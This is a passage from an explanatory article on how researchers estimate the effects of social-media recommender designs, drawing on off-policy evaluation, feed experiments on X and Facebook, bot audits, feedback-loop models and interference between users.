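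Ten views are far too few for a reliable estimate. The two views of C now have most of the weight, and if the user had regretted just one of them, the estimate would have been 0.5 instead of 0.1, making the new system look worse than the old one. This problem is larger for items that the old system showed less often.

The method also needs the correct probabilities for each user. Suppose the old system mostly showed C to people with no interest in dieting, and the company used the overall figure of 0.2 for everyone. The absence of regret among C's viewers would then be weak evidence of how someone recovering from an eating disorder would react. Dividing by the probability for each kind of user fixes this, but only if the company recorded everything the system used to choose what to show.

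### Why add noise to a ranking

The three-item recommender always shows item A to this user, so its records contain no views of B or C by users like this one, and the formula would divide by zero. Adding noise to rankings, as Stray proposes, removes this obstacle by giving every item some chance of being shown.

One way of adding noise is to make an item's probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. With scores of 7, 6.5 and 5, the system shows A 57% of the time, B 35% and C 8%. The company can use the resulting records to evaluate any other rule for choosing among the three, by changing the weights. Suppose users regret half of their views of A and B and none of their views of C. With enough records, the estimated regret rates would be:

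- 46% under the present system.
- 41% if the company bans A.
- 25% if it subtracts predicted regret, which changes the scores to 4, 4.5 and 5.

All three systems add noise in the same way. Stray calls this the "ultimate generalization of A/B testing", which means giving two versions of a product to two random groups of users. An A/B test requires a new group for every version, but a company can use one noisy log to evaluate versions that nobody had thought of when it recorded the log.

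A feed shows a list of items. The 1,700 candidates that X's 2025 system gathered can fill ten places in about 2 × 10³² ways, so the same list would hardly ever appear twice. Analysts therefore need simplifying assumptions, such as that a reaction to one post doesn't depend on the posts around it. Adding noise also means deliberately showing some people items that the system ranks lower for them.

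Stray's caveat about changes in user behaviour follows from the arithmetic. To learn how someone reacts to seeing C ten times in a row, the company needs records of people who have seen that sequence. If the old system shows C one time in five, independently each time, this happens to about one user in ten million. The caveat also covers virality, because other people's choices affect what each user sees, and the log records the choices they made under the old system.

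### Experiments that switch the algorithm off or on

A randomised experiment can measure what people do after weeks on a new design. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference in their later behaviour estimates Δ.

In one of the best-known experiments, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in reverse chronological order during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, 2023) reports that these users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. They also spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

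It would be easy to conclude that the algorithm had no political effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a good reason not to. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had been using the algorithmic feed before and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

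| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On a combined index of political attitudes, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved them by 0.02.

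The last row suggests why. The algorithm introduced people to conservative accounts, which they then followed, and an account that someone follows still appears in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed off it. (This comparison comes from the much smaller group who installed a browser extension.)

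The effect of never having used an algorithm can differ from the effect of switching it off now. If the user in the example follows several dieting accounts because the recommender once suggested them, switching the recommender off today may do little good, even if it caused the problem.

The two groups of users weren't alike, however. Only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, which users have to actively choose, and they were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for these differences left the results much the same, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that less visible traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. The results also come from X in 2023 and depend on its owner's preferences.

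### Experiments that change one part of the ranking

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so even a clear effect doesn't show which change to make. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They built a browser extension that intercepts a user's feed on X, uses a language model to look for hostile or antidemocratic political posts, and reorders the feed before the user sees it. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices.

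The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three days were a baseline with no changes. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 took part in a test of moving hostile posts down and 529 in a test of adding more of them. Each test had its own control group. The extension reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91% in the first test and increased it by 23% in the second.

Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American polarisation. However, the shifts are only about two points on a 100-point scale, and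 the lower ends of the intervals are close to zero. The two tests moved feelings in opposite directions, which makes the result more convincing than either test alone.

People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension moved hostile posts down, but emotions did not differ significantly by the end. The researchers didn't test whether the warmer feelings lasted. They found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, although they say a larger study might find one.

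Gauthier and colleagues found that switching between X's two feeds had no effect on feelings towards the other party. This doesn't contradict Piccardi and colleagues, whose extension made a much more targeted change by removing nearly all of one kind of post from view.

A third approach is to ask people to judge what each design would show them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users, collecting ten tweets from each user's algorithmic timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users answered questions about each tweet without first seeing the tweets as two separate feeds. The algorithm picked more emotional tweets and more that attacked the other side, and these made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Users did not prefer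 the political tweets it picked.

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to assemble a third timeline from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's own views. This resembles replacing predicted engagement with predicted regret, and suggests that such a change could help. But the tweets came from a set of about 20 that the existing designs had already picked, so the result doesn't show what a system trained on such answers would select from millions. The experiment also measured reactions to single tweets, not the effect of using the feed over time.

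### Bots and rewired recommendations

Researchers can run many more tests by replacing people with bots, automated accounts that watch and click according to a script. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used more than 150 Google accounts. Each bot first watched the videos in a real user's history, for half as long as that user had, so that YouTube would treat it like that user. The researchers could then clear the account's history and reuse the account. Researchers can also give two bots the same history and have them behave differently afterward, which is impossible with a single person.

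*Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) used controlled tests of this kind to find out which actions change a homepage. On YouTube, liking and watching videos had the largest effects. On Reddit, almost all of the effect came from the communities a user had joined. X's homepage changed much less in response to any action, though following an account had the most noticeable effect. For a Reddit user who wants to see less about dieting, then, leaving a dieting community should do more than ignoring its posts.

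Sometimes researchers model the alternative design instead of running it. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that bots' feeds leaned Republican. To check whether Republican videos were simply more popular, the researchers modelled the feeds bots would have received if TikTok had ranked videos only by visible measures such as views, likes and shares, and compared these with the real feeds. This can rule out popularity, as measured by those numbers, as the explanation for the lean, but TikTok also has data outsiders can't see, such as how long each person watched.

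These bot studies measure what a system shows but not how it affects people, because a bot has no political opinions to change and can't relapse. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* measured the effects on people, using two designs built from YouTube's real recommendations. After each video, one design offered four options, three of them with the same political slant as that video, while the other offered two from each side. Participants chose up to five videos in a row, so their own choices affected what they were offered next. The effects on polarisation were limited. But five videos in one sitting is very little exposure compared with years of daily use, and the study can't show whether the effects add up over time.

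### How a feedback loop changes the answer

When nobody can run an experiment for years, researchers use mathematical models to work out what a design might do over time. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a matrix factorisation recommender whose users come to like what it shows them. Each round works like this:

1. The system computes a score $s$ for each item as a dot product and picks an item at random, with higher scores more likely. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.
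2. If the score is positive, the user is a little more likely to like the item than predicted. If it is negative, they are a little less likely. This drift is largest for scores of about 0.7 and −0.7, and fades for items about which the user already has a firm opinion.
3. The system sees the reaction and adjusts the user's vector to reduce its error.

For a positive score, the gap between the true and predicted probability is

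$$\gamma\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,K s\,e^{-s^2}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is influenced, and $K$ is about 2.33. Because the user always reacts a little more strongly than predicted, the system always raises its estimate of the preference. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, unless the vector starts at zero, its expected update makes it longer in every round, provided that the items vary in every factor. The system and the user therefore never settle down.

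A small version shows what this does to the measurement of a design change. Take a model with one factor and equal numbers of dieting videos, with an entry of 1, and other videos, with an entry of −1. The user's entry starts at 0.1, so they have only a slight interest in dieting, and γ is 0.5. The company considers a design that learns at a tenth of the speed, similar to one of the remedies that Kalimeris and colleagues test. If we follow the average update, the share of dieting videos in the feed is:

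| Rounds | Old design | Slower learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 57.7% | 55.3% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 58.3% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 92.8% |

The new design lowers the share by about 2 percentage points after one round, 34 after ten and 6 after a hundred. An experiment that stopped after one round would have shown almost none of the benefit, and one that stopped after ten would have made a delay look like a lasting reduction.

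Kalimeris and colleagues ran larger simulations with 100,000 items, of which 1% were problematic. The system showed more and more of the problematic items to users who were inclined to like them, even when the researchers cut these items to 0.1% of the total. Harmless items that resembled the problematic ones led users to them. In this model, a company that deletes nine in ten dieting videos may only delay an interested user from reaching the rest.

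These results depend on the second step, which the model assumes and doesn't test. Real people get bored, and some become disgusted with what they've been watching. The model also defines the user's true preference as the system's prediction plus the drift. By definition, then, anything that slows the system's learning also slows the change in the person, which makes slower learning look better than it might be. The model shows that a feedback loop can reverse the result of a short test, but a company can't use it to predict which result to expect.

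Kalimeris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Facebook, also tested a remedy on real Facebook users. They identified users who had been shown borderline nudity in more than 25% of their videos over a week, and multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for a treatment group. Each group had 37,000 users. After three weeks, treated users were seeing fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions had risen by up to 2%. This is good evidence that the platform could demote the videos without losing engagement. It isn't evidence of drift, because the result would be the same if these users had never wanted so many of the videos.

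### When one user's feed affects another's

All of these comparisons become harder to interpret if the design given to one person affects someone else, which statisticians call interference. Suppose each user sees ten dieting videos a week because the system ranks them highly, and another ten because friends share what the system has shown them. A new design stops the system from recommending the videos. If everyone gets the new design, the number of dieting videos each user sees falls from 20 a week to zero.

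In an experiment, half of the users get the new design, including half of each person's friends. Each person's friends now share five videos instead of ten, which benefits the control group as well. Treated users see those five videos and control users see 15, so the measured effect is ten videos, while the true effect of switching everyone is 20.

The error can be much larger. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a simulation of a post spreading through a network as people reshare it. Making each user 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed how many people it reached, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold. If a company tests the 20% demotion on a random half of its users, the average demotion across the network is roughly 10%, so the post still reaches most people in both groups. The test would show little effect, even though demoting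 the post for everyone would nearly stop it from spreading. Narayanan says the specific numbers aren't important, but the simulation shows that we can't simply scale up the result of a partial test.

Interference can also make a design look better than it is. If a service recommends an online support group with 50 places, treated users may fill them and leave none for the control group. Giving the recommendation to everyone wouldn't create more places.

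People who write posts also respond to the ranking. According to Narayanan, American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. If X moved hostile posts down for everyone, some politicians might write fewer of them. Piccardi and colleagues couldn't have observed this, because changing the feeds of 1,256 people gives politicians no reason to post differently. The effect of a platform-wide change may therefore be larger than they estimated.

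Companies can reduce the problem by assigning whole groups of connected users to the same design, such as everyone in one city. But the precision of the estimate then depends largely on the number of cities rather than the number of users. Some effects, such as a change in how politicians write, also spread between groups however a company divides its users.

### Rare harms, long delays and access

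The harms that matter most are often too rare to detect in an experiment of ordinary size. Suppose one user in 10,000 is hospitalised with an eating disorder each year, and a new design would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 470,000 people in each group for a year. In an experiment with 1,256 people, the expected number of hospitalisations would be about 0.1.

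Researchers can instead measure something more common, such as how many dieting videos people watch or how they feel about their bodies. The experiment then needs far fewer people, but researchers still have to show that the measure predicts hospitalisation and that changing it changes the risk. Recruiting only people at high risk would also reduce the number needed, but it would be hard to justify showing them more dieting videos, as the second test by Piccardi and colleagues showed its participants more hostile posts.

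Delayed outcomes make the effect harder to measure. If an illness takes three years to develop, the company will probably have changed its recommender many times before the results arrive, and some participants will have left. Stray and colleagues count optimising for long-term outcomes among the main open problems in the field.

A platform can run large experiments at any time, but Stray points out that looking for problems may not be in its interest. The platform also doesn't have everyone's medical records, so even an experiment with half a million users in each group wouldn't be enough by itself. Stray would like external auditors to decide what to measure using the platform's internal data, and expects privacy concerns and expense to keep outside experiments small.

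Researchers without that access have used workarounds. Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X offered and relied on participants to report whether they had kept to it. 85% said they mostly or always had. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes it as a technical workaround that made X's cooperation unnecessary. The extension worked only in Chrome and Edge on a computer, so the study left out people who use X only on a phone.

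An extension also works only with posts that X has already chosen to send. To increase the number of hostile posts people saw, Piccardi and colleagues had to add posts from other participants' feeds. An outsider with such a tool could test how moving A down the feed affects people, but not how retraining the company's model on regret would affect them, because retraining requires the company's training data and its full stock of videos.
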